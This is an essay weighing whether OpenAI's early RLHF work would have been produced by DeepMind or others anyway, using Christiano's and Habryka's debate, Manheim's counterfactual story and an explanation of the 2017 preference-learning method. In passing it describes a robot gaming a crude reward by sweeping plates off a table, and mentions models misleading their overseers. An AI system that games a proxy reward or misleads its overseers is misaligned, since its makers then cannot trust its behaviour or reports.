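# Would OpenAI's Early Alignment Results Have Arrived Without It? The Evidence from DeepMind and Academic Research

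## The question, and what a parallel effort can show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on people's judgments. A person compares two pieces of behavior, or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. Training on many such choices moves the system toward what people pick. OpenAI published a series of papers on the method from 2017 to 2022, then used it to train its chatbot, ChatGPT. RLHF is the best-known early result of OpenAI's work on AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend.

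DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, supplied three of the 2017 paper's six authors, and university researchers had trained simpler systems on human judgments for years before that. If OpenAI had never done this work, would somebody else have produced the same results, and how much later? The answer affects how much credit or blame OpenAI deserves. The online thread *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* contains the principle that a discovery probably made little difference if someone else would have made it shortly afterwards anyway.

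Nobody can rerun the history of AI without OpenAI, so the evidence is the record of what other teams did, when they did it, and what they took from OpenAI. If used carefully, that record narrows the range of plausible answers.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. The rule that picks "on" or "off" is its policy. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater roughly at random. Over many rounds, training adjusts the policy toward choices that earned more reward, until it turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one. In modern systems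 the policy is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, and it picks moves in a game or writes text.

A thermostat's reward is easy to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper, gives a harder example: a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it's not clear which function of camera pixels and joint angles amounts to a clean table. A programmer can write a rough stand-in, such as "fewer objects on the table", but then the robot can score well by sweeping the plates onto the floor. This is an alignment problem because a system can do very well on the reward as written and still not do what its makers wanted.

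OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, compares two ways of training a simulated robot to do a backflip. In one, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by 1 plus 0.3 times the robot's height, with smaller terms for the work in the joints and for backward drift. The value 0.3 does not follow from the idea of a backflip. The robot did flip, but the researchers called the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip it learned from about 900 human choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

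People can recognize a good backflip even when they can't write a formula for one. But a reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of practice, and no one can score all of it. RLHF therefore uses a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which behavior a person would prefer. A person sees pairs taken from a small sample of the policy's behavior and says which of the two is better. Each such judgment is called a preference comparison. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit these comparisons. The difference between two scores gives the predicted probability that a person would choose one behavior over the other, much as the difference between two chess ratings gives the predicted chance that one player beats the other. The reward model can then score everything the policy does without further human input, and the policy trains to score well. As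 the policy's behavior changes, people compare new samples and the process repeats.

Language models need a few changes, which Lambert sets out. The prompt takes the place of the room's temperature, the whole answer counts as a single action, and the reward model gives that answer one score. The policy doesn't begin at random either. It begins as a model that has already learned to continue text from the web, and it usually goes through supervised fine-tuning first, in which it learns to imitate good example answers with no reward model involved. After that, training maximizes

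average reward-model score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β is a number that the designers choose. The second term is there because a reward model is only a stand-in for the people whose choices it learned from. A policy that drifts far enough from its starting point tends to end up producing text that scores well and that nobody likes.

Four of OpenAI's publications are at issue. Lambert's short history of the field includes all of them.

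| Year | Result | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Human-preferences paper, written with DeepMind | Trained game players and simulated robots on comparisons of short video clips |
| 2019 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Moved the method to language models |
| 2020 | Summarization paper | Trained language models to write summaries that people prefer |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Trained a general model to follow users' instructions |

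OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Lambert gives RLHF much of the credit for ChatGPT's success, though not everyone agrees. He describes RLHF as one of several stages companies now use to finish a language model.

### Whether, when, and in what form

Without OpenAI, a result could have never arrived at all, which is plausible for an ordinary piece of research. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews surveys of scientists, protein databases and word counts in journals, and concludes that two teams reach the same result at about the same time in perhaps 2 to 3 percent of cases. If that is the yearly chance that someone else publishes a given idea, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is between 54 and 67 percent. Patent records suggest a much lower rate of simultaneous discovery.

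Important problems attract more people, though. In the protein data that Clancy reports, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy supposes, but has not measured, a 10 percent chance each year that someone else would reach an important idea. At that rate, the chance of a twenty-year gap would fall to 12 percent. Someone else would have an even chance of getting there within about 27 years at 2.5 percent a year, and within six and a half years at 10 percent. These estimates hold only if the yearly chance stays constant, which Clancy doubts.

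Other writers on invention are far more confident that someone else would have made the same discovery. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies, showing that two or more teams independently invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's stronger 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and mentions that other scientists repeated many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries without knowing of his work. These claims probably differ from Clancy's 2 to 3 percent largely because they count different things. A list of significant technologies leaves out the thousands of small results that nobody else was pursuing.

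RLHF is considered significant now, but it matters a great deal whether it already looked significant in 2017. Clancy expects the least redundancy among ideas whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight. Few people pursue such ideas, so if one team gives up, another may not take its place for a long time.

Most of the argument is about the counterfactual delay, which is how much later a result would have arrived had OpenAI not produced it. Even if someone else was bound to produce the result, the delay could have been four months or six years.

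The results could also have taken a different form. Clancy pictures a tree whose trunk is robust but whose branches and twigs could easily have grown elsewhere. Without OpenAI, other researchers might have asked people for number ratings instead of comparisons, or tried the method first on some task other than summaries. Clancy describes a study of the First World War that offers some evidence of separate communities drifting apart in this way. During the war, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent relative to their earlier share, and the titles of papers on the two sides became less alike with each year of fighting. Title words are a coarse measure, but this suggests the two sides were working on different things rather than making the same discoveries twice. The less another team's method resembles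 OpenAI's version of RLHF, the more debatable it is whether the two count as the same result.

Dates also mean little unless we say what happened on them. Someone first has the idea that a machine could learn its reward from human judgments, then someone demonstrates it on a small problem, later someone demonstrates it at scale, on systems of the size and difficulty that people care about, and eventually a company uses it in a product. Years can pass between these steps. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as academic work from 2012 and 2014, and they claim scale as their main contribution. Their paper is therefore a demonstration at scale for simulated robots and video games, but for language models it is closer to an untried idea. An academic demonstration on a toy problem in 2012 is good evidence that the idea didn't depend on OpenAI, but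 weak evidence about how soon some company would have paid to run it on a large language model.

### What another team's date can show

Suppose that OpenAI reached a result at time T1 and another team reached the same result, at the same stage, at a later time T2. How well the gap T2 − T1 measures the delay that would have occurred without OpenAI depends on where the other team got its methods and its people.

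An independent effort is one that reached the result without relying on OpenAI's papers, staff or collaboration. Take OpenAI's work away and such a team carries on as before and gets there at T2. The result therefore arrives by T2 at the latest, and

delay ≤ T2 − T1.

This is an upper bound, and the true delay may be much shorter, since another team might have got there sooner. The bound holds whether OpenAI's researchers would have left the subject or done the same work for another employer. If they had done it elsewhere, the delay would shrink, perhaps to zero, and the results might even have arrived earlier than they did.

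The gap can be too low a ceiling on the delay, because a team that has read none of OpenAI's papers may still hear that OpenAI has succeeded. That news can make the team hurry, or persuade its managers to fund a project they had been putting off, which would make T2 earlier than in a world without OpenAI. Joint work is also a problem for this method. The 2017 paper has one date for both laboratories, so by itself it gives no T2 for DeepMind.

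A downstream effort is one that built on OpenAI's papers or whose members had worked at OpenAI. Its date doesn't set a maximum for how long the result would have taken without OpenAI, because the same team might then have needed another year or never started. The gap between OpenAI's result and the downstream one doesn't set a minimum either. Even if a team with OpenAI's paper took eighteen months, the paper may have led a rival to drop the same project, which the rival might otherwise have finished within a year.

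Clancy points out that people capable of rediscovering something usually hear about the discovery and then work on something else, which is why a search for later rediscoveries finds so few. They have a reason to stop, because teams that lose a race get less recognition. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied races between teams in structural biology, the field that works out the shapes of proteins, and found that the losers were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21 percent fewer citations. In an earlier draft, Hill and Stein (2023) found the losers only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. But these teams had already done the work when they lost, and a team that hears the news halfway through has more reason to quit. There is also evidence from patents. When the American patent office began to publish applications after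 18 months, without waiting for its decision, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 percent, according to research that Clancy cites. Publication therefore seems to discourage some duplication, by a modest amount in that setting, but it is hard to say how far this applies to machine learning.

The whole rule fits in one line. For each team other than OpenAI, let S be the date on which that team would have reached the result if OpenAI had not. Then

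delay = (the earliest S among all the teams) − T1.

For an independent team, S is the date on record. For a downstream team, S is unknown and probably later than that date. A team that gave up also has an S, but there is no date on record for it.

In an invented example, the Alder laboratory publishes a method in January 2020. The Birch laboratory, which has never seen Alder's work, develops the same method in September 2021. Cedar reads Alder's paper, builds on it, and has the method running in June 2020. Dogwood is halfway through the same project when Alder publishes, and stops after seeing the paper. It would otherwise have finished in November 2020.

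Birch's date shows that Alder's work brought the method forward by at most 20 months. Cedar's gap is only five months, and someone who took it as an estimate of the delay would conclude that Alder hardly mattered. The true delay is ten months, because Dogwood would have been next, assuming that Cedar would have taken longer than ten months without the paper. A historian could not learn this from the published record, because Dogwood never published anything.

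If Dogwood had been nearly done in January and would have finished in March 2020, the true delay would be two months. That is less than Cedar's five, so Cedar's gap is not a lower bound. If Birch and Dogwood did not exist, Cedar's gap would still be five months, but the true delay could be five years, because Cedar might never have thought of the method. And if Birch did exist but its September 2021 result was a small demonstration, while Alder's was already a working product, the 20-month gap would limit the delay to a small demonstration but not the delay to a product.

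## The case that the results would have come anyway

Paul Christiano, who did as much as anyone to make RLHF work, thinks other people would have done it without him. He was the first author of the 2017 human-preferences paper and later led the OpenAI team that applied the method to language models. In January 2023, two years after leaving the company, he published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which defended that work against people in AI safety who thought it had done harm by making AI more useful and profitable. In the comments, he wrote that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later" and that OpenAI did it before it was a big deal commercially.

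This position helps his defense, because slightly hastening something that was about to happen anyway can't do much harm. But it also means giving up most of the credit for his best-known work, so it isn't purely self-serving.

### Why someone else would have done it

Since 2015 Christiano had regarded training on human judgments as the simplest plausible strategy for alignment, much simpler than writing a formula for everything humans value. When one commenter seemed to suggest that the labs might never have thought of applying reinforcement learning to language models, Christiano replied that this was never remotely plausible, judging by his conversations with people at OpenAI before he started on RLHF.

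Paul Christiano's confidence is easier to understand given a more general view he described in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019. He said that problems that make sense on paper tend to be fairly easy if they have a solution at all. Many solvable algorithm problems take about a year of effort, he thought, and many of the rest take ten or a hundred. If RLHF was the one-year kind, any competent team that wanted it could have developed it. His own team took somewhat longer. He planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but the team completed its first project in 2019, partly because it had to build a lot of infrastructure. He estimates that his original schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic, but even with the delay, the work took a small team a short time.

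Companies would have had a financial motive to develop RLHF. Christiano wrote in his 2023 post that RLHF was still not very important to AI companies' profits, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well and other tricks could fix the obvious problems. He expected it to become more important as models improved, which would give more people a reason to develop it. He called the outcome increasingly "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it.

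Christiano also points to John Schulman, who led the OpenAI team that, as Christiano understood it, built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and moved to language models after the success of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Christiano thinks Schulman would have made that move even if RLHF had not existed, and that he "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good".

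With the words "something else equally good," Christiano allows that a different method might have emerged. He thinks that without RLHF, cruder alternatives would most likely have worked just as well. He also mentions that models might have become so good at predicting human judgments that developers would no longer have needed to collect those judgments specially. In Clancy's picture of the tree, the trunk is then a system trained toward what people approve of, and the 2017 method is one branch.

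This argument has some problems when applied to OpenAI. Christiano was asking what would have happened if he and other safety-minded researchers had not worked on RLHF. Schulman is a good answer to that question, but he worked at OpenAI too. Without the company, he would presumably have worked elsewhere, and it's hard to say on what. GPT-3, which drew him to language models, also came from OpenAI. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the type of network that GPT-3 uses, but Christiano lists Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively among the things that shaped the industry. The commercial pressure his argument relies on might have built up later if OpenAI hadn't been there to create it.

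Christiano's account of the years before 2017 is also awkward for him. Most machine learning researchers he talked to then, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical for mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in its deeper difficulties. The idea may therefore have been common while few people believed it would work, and the 2017 paper added evidence that a practical amount of human feedback was enough. Without that paper, someone else would have had to find that out by trying, and people don't usually pursue a method they believe is impractical.

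I think these two facts are consistent if the delay differs a lot between results. If other teams would have taken up RLHF only "later when it mattered", as Christiano puts it, the first demonstrations could have come years later than they did, while a product that follows instructions might have come at nearly the same time. He gives no date, but he is clear that RLHF didn't yet matter commercially in 2017.

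### A few tenths of a percent

In a footnote he added to the 2023 post long after writing it, Christiano says he would "wildly guess" that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 made AI progress a few tenths of a percent faster during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He guesses that this put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI but not the top 10, though he says there is room for debate in both directions.

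The two figures agree, since 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the 1,461 days in those four years is three to seven days. But they are about AI progress in general, not the counterfactual delay to RLHF, and they cover his part in early language-model training as well as RLHF. He regards the involvement of safety-minded people in training language models as the better argument that their work did harm.

A tiny effect on AI progress is compatible with either a short or a long delay to RLHF. If having RLHF makes AI progress 1 percent faster, and OpenAI's work brought RLHF forward by one year, then powerful AI arrives 3.65 days sooner. The gain is the same if RLHF makes progress only 0.2 percent faster but would have taken another five years to appear without OpenAI. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't infer the length of the delay from his estimate. Someone who accepts his estimate of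 a few days could still think that RLHF would have taken until 2022 without OpenAI.

Christiano made a separate guess for ChatGPT: if OpenAI had never released it, powerful AI would probably have come one to four weeks later, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. He reasoned that people had badly underestimated language models and that something, probably the release of GPT-4, would soon have corrected them. Oliver Habryka, who argued with him at length in the comments, thought the effect was larger. Christiano's guess is also about timelines, and it is weak evidence of when another company would have trained a model on human preferences.

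### "You could have waited"

The objection to his early RLHF work that Christiano finds most compelling is that others would have done RLHF anyway, so he could have waited and worked on methods that suit smaller models in the meantime. He did the work largely to make more ambitious methods possible, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges who is right, and decomposition, which splits a hard question into pieces that a person can check with AI help. He says most of this follow-up work didn't work that well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models.

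He calls this a big miscalculation. He had expected debate and decomposition to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and he was off by about a factor of 100. An early sign of trouble came in mid-2017, when he and Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher who introduced GPT-style training, built a prototype of RLHF for language models using an older kind of network. It didn't look promising enough to scale up.

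The objection becomes clearer with dates. As before, T1 is when OpenAI got RLHF working and S is when someone else would have. Let M be when models became good enough for the follow-up work. Follow-up work can't begin until both RLHF and adequate models exist, so

head start for follow-up work = max(S, M) − max(T1, M),

where max picks the later of two dates. Take T1 as 2019 and, purely for illustration, M as 2022. If another team would have had RLHF by 2021, OpenAI's work came two years early, but the follow-up work starts in 2022 either way and gains nothing. If the other team would have needed until 2024, OpenAI's work came five years early and the follow-up work gains two. The objection is therefore strongest when the delay is short, and it weakens if RLHF would have been slow to arrive without OpenAI.

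This counts only the value of RLHF as an ingredient, but Christiano's case for starting early is broader. He thinks it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has put the basic solution into practice. A researcher who says that RLHF would fail in some subtle way won't persuade many people unless someone has built it and seen the failure. He also thinks that people learn more about how such methods fail by building and studying them than by arguing in advance, and that experience turning theory into working systems carries over to later proposals, even very different ones.

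Some of these benefits also had to wait for bigger models. A small model can't mislead its overseers in many interesting ways, so researchers learn less from studying its attempts. But they could benefit almost at once from learning that RLHF needed a manageable amount of human data. Christiano says that much of the older alignment research is necessary only if learning from human judgments takes too much data. He gives the example of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from indirect evidence such as their behavior. Its main advantage in many cases is that it needs less human data, and he expects its conclusions to be worse than those of RLHF. A researcher deciding in 2017 whether to spend years on such methods could use the finding about RLHF, whatever the size of language models at the time.

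The case for an early start also depends on whether later researchers could have caught up. *a note about differential technological development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides alignment work into parallel labor, which many people can do side by side, and serial labor, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Extra researchers can make up lost time on parallel work but not much on serial work, so if RLHF was an early step in a long sequence, having it sooner was worth more. But the same post objects to speeding up AI to get a bit more alignment work done, because doing so uses up the serial time that remains. If Christiano's estimate of a few days is right, RLHF used up very little of that time. If it used up months, the early start looks less worthwhile, particularly since the follow-up work couldn't use much of it.

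### Whether inevitable work can still be valuable

One commenter on Christiano's post argued that if people would have done RLHF anyway, his work on it made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable.

Christiano rejected both halves of the commenter's argument. On the first, he wrote that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that in most of science and engineering this is the main kind of effect anything has. He pointed out that, by the commenter's logic, scaling up language models would also make no difference to the arrival of general AI, since somebody would have scaled them up eventually. People who worry about AI progress don't accept that reasoning about the companies doing the scaling. On the second, he argued that a harmful effect should be weighed against the benefits and doesn't settle the matter by itself.

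He seems right about this. If someone else would have produced RLHF a year later, OpenAI's work deserves credit for the good and blame for the harm that RLHF did during that year, but not for everything done with it since. The commenter's argument works only if the delay would have been close to zero, and neither he nor Christiano gave evidence that it would have been.

The effect of doing the work "in a different way" is harder to bound, because it could in principle outlast the delay. Christiano thinks it was good to steer people toward a clean and flexible method instead of something "more hacky or with no knob to change the reward function". A reward model is such a knob, because developers who want different behavior can collect new judgments and retrain it. Special fixes might leave them with nothing to adjust, and if companies had settled on those first, they might have kept them for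 years.

But Christiano undercuts this elsewhere in the post. Responding to the worry that RLHF covers up deeper problems, he says that people who run into a problem RLHF can fix will probably use RLHF later, and that doing so gets easier over time. If so, cruder methods would have been used only temporarily, and the benefit of skipping them ends roughly when another team would have introduced RLHF.

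The harms may be smaller than the delay suggests, because later progress can make up for lost time. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, researchers would later make up about half of that delay, or perhaps two thirds, by finding the easy improvements faster. He thought that without ChatGPT, the moment of alarm would probably have come with GPT-4 or, failing that, the next model, leaving less time to prepare for dangerous systems. He still thought ChatGPT's publicity had probably been bad on balance, though much less bad than speeding up AI as a whole.

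In the same interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano how to recognize theoretical work that will matter in practice. Christiano said RLHF wasn't a very good example. He called it a simple and natural thing to do, said he had expected it to happen at some point, and described his contribution as "mostly a case of acceleration". He contrasted it with his research at the time of the interview, which aimed at a formal account of what makes a good explanation of a neural network's behavior. He said that work was strange and difficult enough that it might never happen even if it was a really good idea.

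## The case that they would not have come soon without OpenAI

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano published his defense, didn't believe that other people would have produced RLHF on time. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he pointed out that in the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab focused mainly on making AI more powerful had set up its own RLHF pipeline. This suggests that any strong financial motive to build one did not make companies act quickly.

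GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly two and a half years later. Habryka put the interval at a year and a half, so the actual dates make his point stronger.

OpenAI published the method in papers in 2019 and 2020, and Christiano says the later one polished it until it seemed ready for production. For two years, any company with a large language model could read how to do it. If companies were slow to copy a published method, they would presumably have been slower to invent it.

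Christiano replied that models had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. A lack of human feedback therefore doesn't fully explain the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Also, in January 2023 Habryka could know only about the pipelines that companies had announced or that people in the field talked about.

### Which teams count

Anthropic was the obvious counterexample, since it published its own work on training language models with human preferences in 2022. Habryka left it out because it had "in substantial parts the same employees" as OpenAI. That seems fair, because former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, so its work stemmed from OpenAI's.

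He didn't accept Schulman as an example either. He thought Schulman also cared about safety, and guessed that Schulman would have stayed away from RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would help companies sell language models. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. The published record can't show which of them was right about Schulman's motives.

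Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams at other organizations that did not result from Christiano's involvement and were not influenced by his opinion. This is a stricter test than independence from OpenAI, because a researcher who took up human feedback after a conversation with Christiano would fail it even if they had never read an OpenAI paper.

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, DeepMind announced Sparrow, a dialogue agent trained partly with RLHF. Habryka's statement that no other capabilities lab had a pipeline therefore looks too strong, unless he didn't count DeepMind as a capabilities lab. But DeepMind researchers had written the 2017 paper with Christiano. Geoffrey Irving, who started the larger OpenAI team that brought RLHF to language models in 2018, later left for DeepMind. Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, moved the other way and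 took over Christiano's team at OpenAI when Christiano left in 2021.

Some companies took much longer. Lambert's *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (Interconnects, October 2023) says that previously skeptical companies like Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, were trying very hard to hire engineers to build RLHF, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. This is only a passing remark, and it can also support Christiano, because companies that had doubted the method came around within a year once it looked commercially important. But they did so after OpenAI had shown them a successful product, and without OpenAI, someone else would have had to provide that example.

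### Why nobody else had tried

Habryka remembered Christiano explaining the lack of other teams working on RLHF in earlier conversations, though he warned that his memory might be wrong. As he recalled the argument, more people focused on capabilities would have been working on RLHF if it had been holding back the sale of language models, so it probably wasn't. Habryka also remembered people who defended work on RLHF saying that it would plausibly not happen without them. Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF would never happen.

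After ChatGPT came out, Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of its impact. If he was right, companies had spent years overlooking something very valuable, and there is little reason to think they would have noticed it by any particular date. If Christiano was right that RLHF added little, companies had no commercial reason to develop it in 2020 or 2021. Either way, commercial pressure alone doesn't seem to have been close to producing RLHF in those years, though Christiano can still argue that the pressure was about to grow.

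Habryka tried to put a number on how much the companies had missed. He estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, and that the total varies by about 50 percent depending on the year. He attributed about half of that variation to whether particular products take off, so

$200–500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50–125 billion.

For ChatGPT to be worth $10 billion of extra investment, it would have to account for 8 to 20 percent of this amount. He thought that was about right for the most successful AI product to date.

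Christiano first called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable, but after seeing how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he said he would probably agree. He still thought it was better to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. Similarly, we can't tell from RLHF's dollar value how much later it would have arrived without OpenAI.

Christiano thought he and Habryka had a lasting difference in outlook. He tends to think that fundamentals matter more, while Habryka tends to see events as more contingent and random. Someone who agrees with Christiano will read the lack of RLHF teams in 2022 as a sign that conditions weren't yet right for the method, while someone who agrees with Habryka will read it as a sign that the method could have gone unused for much longer.

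### What researchers believed before 2017

Some of the best evidence for Habryka's side is the skepticism about expensive human evaluations that Christiano describes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

An experiment could answer that doubt. When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered a simple one in which a program would replace the human judges and apply a fixed rule. If the system learned from a practical number of the program's judgments, it could presumably learn from a practical number of human ones. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, convinced him that going straight to real human feedback would be more compelling. Christiano calls the resulting project "surprisingly successful", so even he seems to have been unsure how well it would work.

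Skepticism of this kind can last a long time, because the people who hold it don't run the experiment that would correct it.

Suppose that 50 laboratories could have run the experiment, and each had a 5 percent chance of trying it in any given year. The chance that at least one of them would try within a year is then

1 − 0.95^50 = 92 percent,

and there would be an even chance of someone trying within about three months. Now suppose that skepticism ruled out all but three of the laboratories. The chance falls to 14 percent a year, and it takes about four and a half years to reach an even chance. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the laboratories decide independently, but they show how much a widespread belief can affect the delay even if it changes nothing about how hard the work is.

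But the delay depends on when the first team tries, and one capable team can go ahead even if most researchers are skeptical. DeepMind's part in the 2017 paper and the academic work before it show that at least a few people outside OpenAI were willing to try. Christiano also describes only the people he talked to, and he doesn't say how many.

### A world without safety-minded labs

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay the researcher David Manheim posted to LessWrong on October 5, 2025, takes the argument much further. Manheim imagines that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, never talked to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis or OpenAI's Sam Altman. In this world, nobody outside science fiction takes general AI seriously, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist.

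If OpenAI had not existed, Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs would have done most of the research, using reinforcement learning for tasks like routing traffic and running ad auctions. The first very large language models would have appeared in 2021 as an ordinary cloud service, and they would have been weaker than GPT-3. Companies would have had little interest in training models at scale, and even less in collecting human preference data and training on it, because the data is expensive and they could add a blacklist later.

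Christiano expects companies to want RLHF once they have products to sell. In the essay, companies sell language models but find cheaper ways to deal with bad behavior. Customers learn to write prompts that avoid the models' faults. Sellers offer fine-tuning to match a customer's "brand voice", and after embarrassing failures they add dashboards to monitor the models. Davidmanheim argues in the comments that people think of these problems as alignment only because they took general AI seriously when they designed language models, and that otherwise they would see mistakes as errors to patch one at a time.

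If he is right that the same worry about advanced AI produced both labs, DeepMind's work can't serve as a control group for OpenAI's. DeepMind's interest in human feedback doesn't show what a purely commercial company would have done.

This objection doesn't apply in the same way to a world that lacks only OpenAI. DeepMind and its worries about AI would still exist, and any work it did independently would still limit the delay.

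| What changes | Who could still develop RLHF |
| --- | --- |
| Safety-minded researchers leave RLHF alone | Commercially minded teams anywhere, including at OpenAI |
| OpenAI never exists | DeepMind, other companies, universities, and OpenAI's researchers in other jobs |
| Nobody worries about advanced AI | Google, Microsoft, Chinese labs and universities |

RLHF also appears in the essay's imagined world, though late. In its version of 2026, academics publish a meta-analysis of earlier studies on reinforcement learning from human preferences in business software, so others must have tried it several times by then. Even without any safety-minded labs, the method reaches language models at most about four years after InstructGPT. Much of that delay comes from slower progress on the models themselves, since companies in the story don't train with as much computing power as GPT-3.5 until 2025.

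Davidmanheim writes that "none of this is evidence" and calls his account merely a story. He wrote it partly to challenge another story he considers equally fictitious, that without the safety-minded labs, AI progress would have been slower and there would have been more time to prepare.

One commenter thought that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much more like ours. Different people and companies might lead, there would be less work on alignment, and AI progress might be six months to a year behind. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in introductory philosophy classes, and many people remembered IBM's Deep Blue computer beating the world chess champion in 1997. Engineers with better neural networks would still have wanted to beat people at Go and build much better chatbots. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky had helped connect founders with funders. But many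 people were pursuing similar opportunities, so some other combination of them would have done something similar, perhaps a bit later or a bit less well.

Davidmanheim replied that people who argue this way seem to assume that technology is predetermined. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook would have focused on language models if they had led the field. He also said people abandoned solar power for a couple of decades in the 1970s and 1980s, even though the technology was accessible. Solar power isn't a very good example, because the oil crises of the 1970s brought a lot of government money into solar research. It also needed factories before it could become cheap, while a small team was enough to develop RLHF.

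The commenter's estimated delay of six months to a year is for AI as a whole. If a world without OpenAI also had less alignment work, RLHF could be delayed longer than language models. But a company trying to build a much better chatbot has an obvious reason to find out which answers people like.

Another commenter suggested that the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, might have arrived at large language models on their own. Davidmanheim replied that Replika's early chatbots didn't scale well and that the company switched fairly early to a model based on OpenAI's GPT-2. Replika's history therefore can't show what the company would have managed without OpenAI.

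### What the two sides need to find out

Nobody can check what Schulman would have done or what Microsoft would have built in 2021 if OpenAI had not existed, but much of the disagreement is about things that did happen.

One of these is how much was new in 2017. If university researchers had already shown that a system could learn a hard task from a practical amount of human feedback, the skeptics Christiano met had missed published evidence, and another team could have built on it. If the earlier work covered only small problems, their doubt was reasonable, and someone would have had to spend time and money to overcome it.

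Habryka's argument is much weaker if even one other company was training language models on human preferences by 2022 with people and methods that owed little to OpenAI.

DeepMind had the staff, the computers and a stated interest in the problem. Its researchers may have been following their own plan or continuing what they had started with Christiano. If the plan was their own, DeepMind would probably have carried on without OpenAI, and the delay would have been fairly short.

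Finally, simpler methods may have been good enough. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with supervised training on good dialogues. Habryka disagreed, and he later cited the troubles of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence. If Christiano was right, users in a world without OpenAI might have gone years without RLHF and hardly noticed.

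## How much of the 2017 paper was new, and whose it was

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed that a few hours of human judgment were enough to train a modern reinforcement learning system. Most of their method was older. University researchers had been studying how to learn goals from people's rankings since at least 2011, and the paper's central formula dates from 1952. How much difference OpenAI made therefore depends on how hard it was to get an old method working on difficult tasks, and on how much of that work DeepMind did or could have done.

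### Three processes side by side

The system runs the steps of RLHF at the same time, so the policy practices while a person compares clips and a training routine fits the reward model to the answers. Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can also call a tie or click "can't tell", and the training routine leaves out the "can't tell" answers. The policy never receives the real score of the game or task.

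The researchers also had to remove other hints about the goal. They covered each game's on-screen score with a black box. They dropped the usual rule that ends a robot simulation when the robot falls over, because a learning algorithm can work out from that alone that falling is bad.

To learn more from each question, the researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the person's answers, then asked about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, though, random pairs worked better.

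### From rewards to a probability

A person's answer is only "left" or "right", but the reward model has to give a number to every moment of play. The formula that connects the two starts by adding up the predicted rewards over each clip. If R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B, then

P(the person prefers A) = e^(R_A) ÷ (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Then e² is 7.39 and e¹ is 2.72, so the chance that the person prefers A is 7.39 ÷ 10.11, or 73 percent. Only the gap between the totals counts, so totals of 12 and 11 would also give 73 percent.

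When the gap is large, the formula leaves almost no room for slips. At a gap of 10, a person would pick the worse clip about once in 22,000 tries, and real people click the wrong button far more often than that. The researchers therefore assume that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, and picks A in half of those cases. For the example, this gives

0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50% = 71%.

| Gap between the totals | Formula alone | With 10% random answers |
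| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

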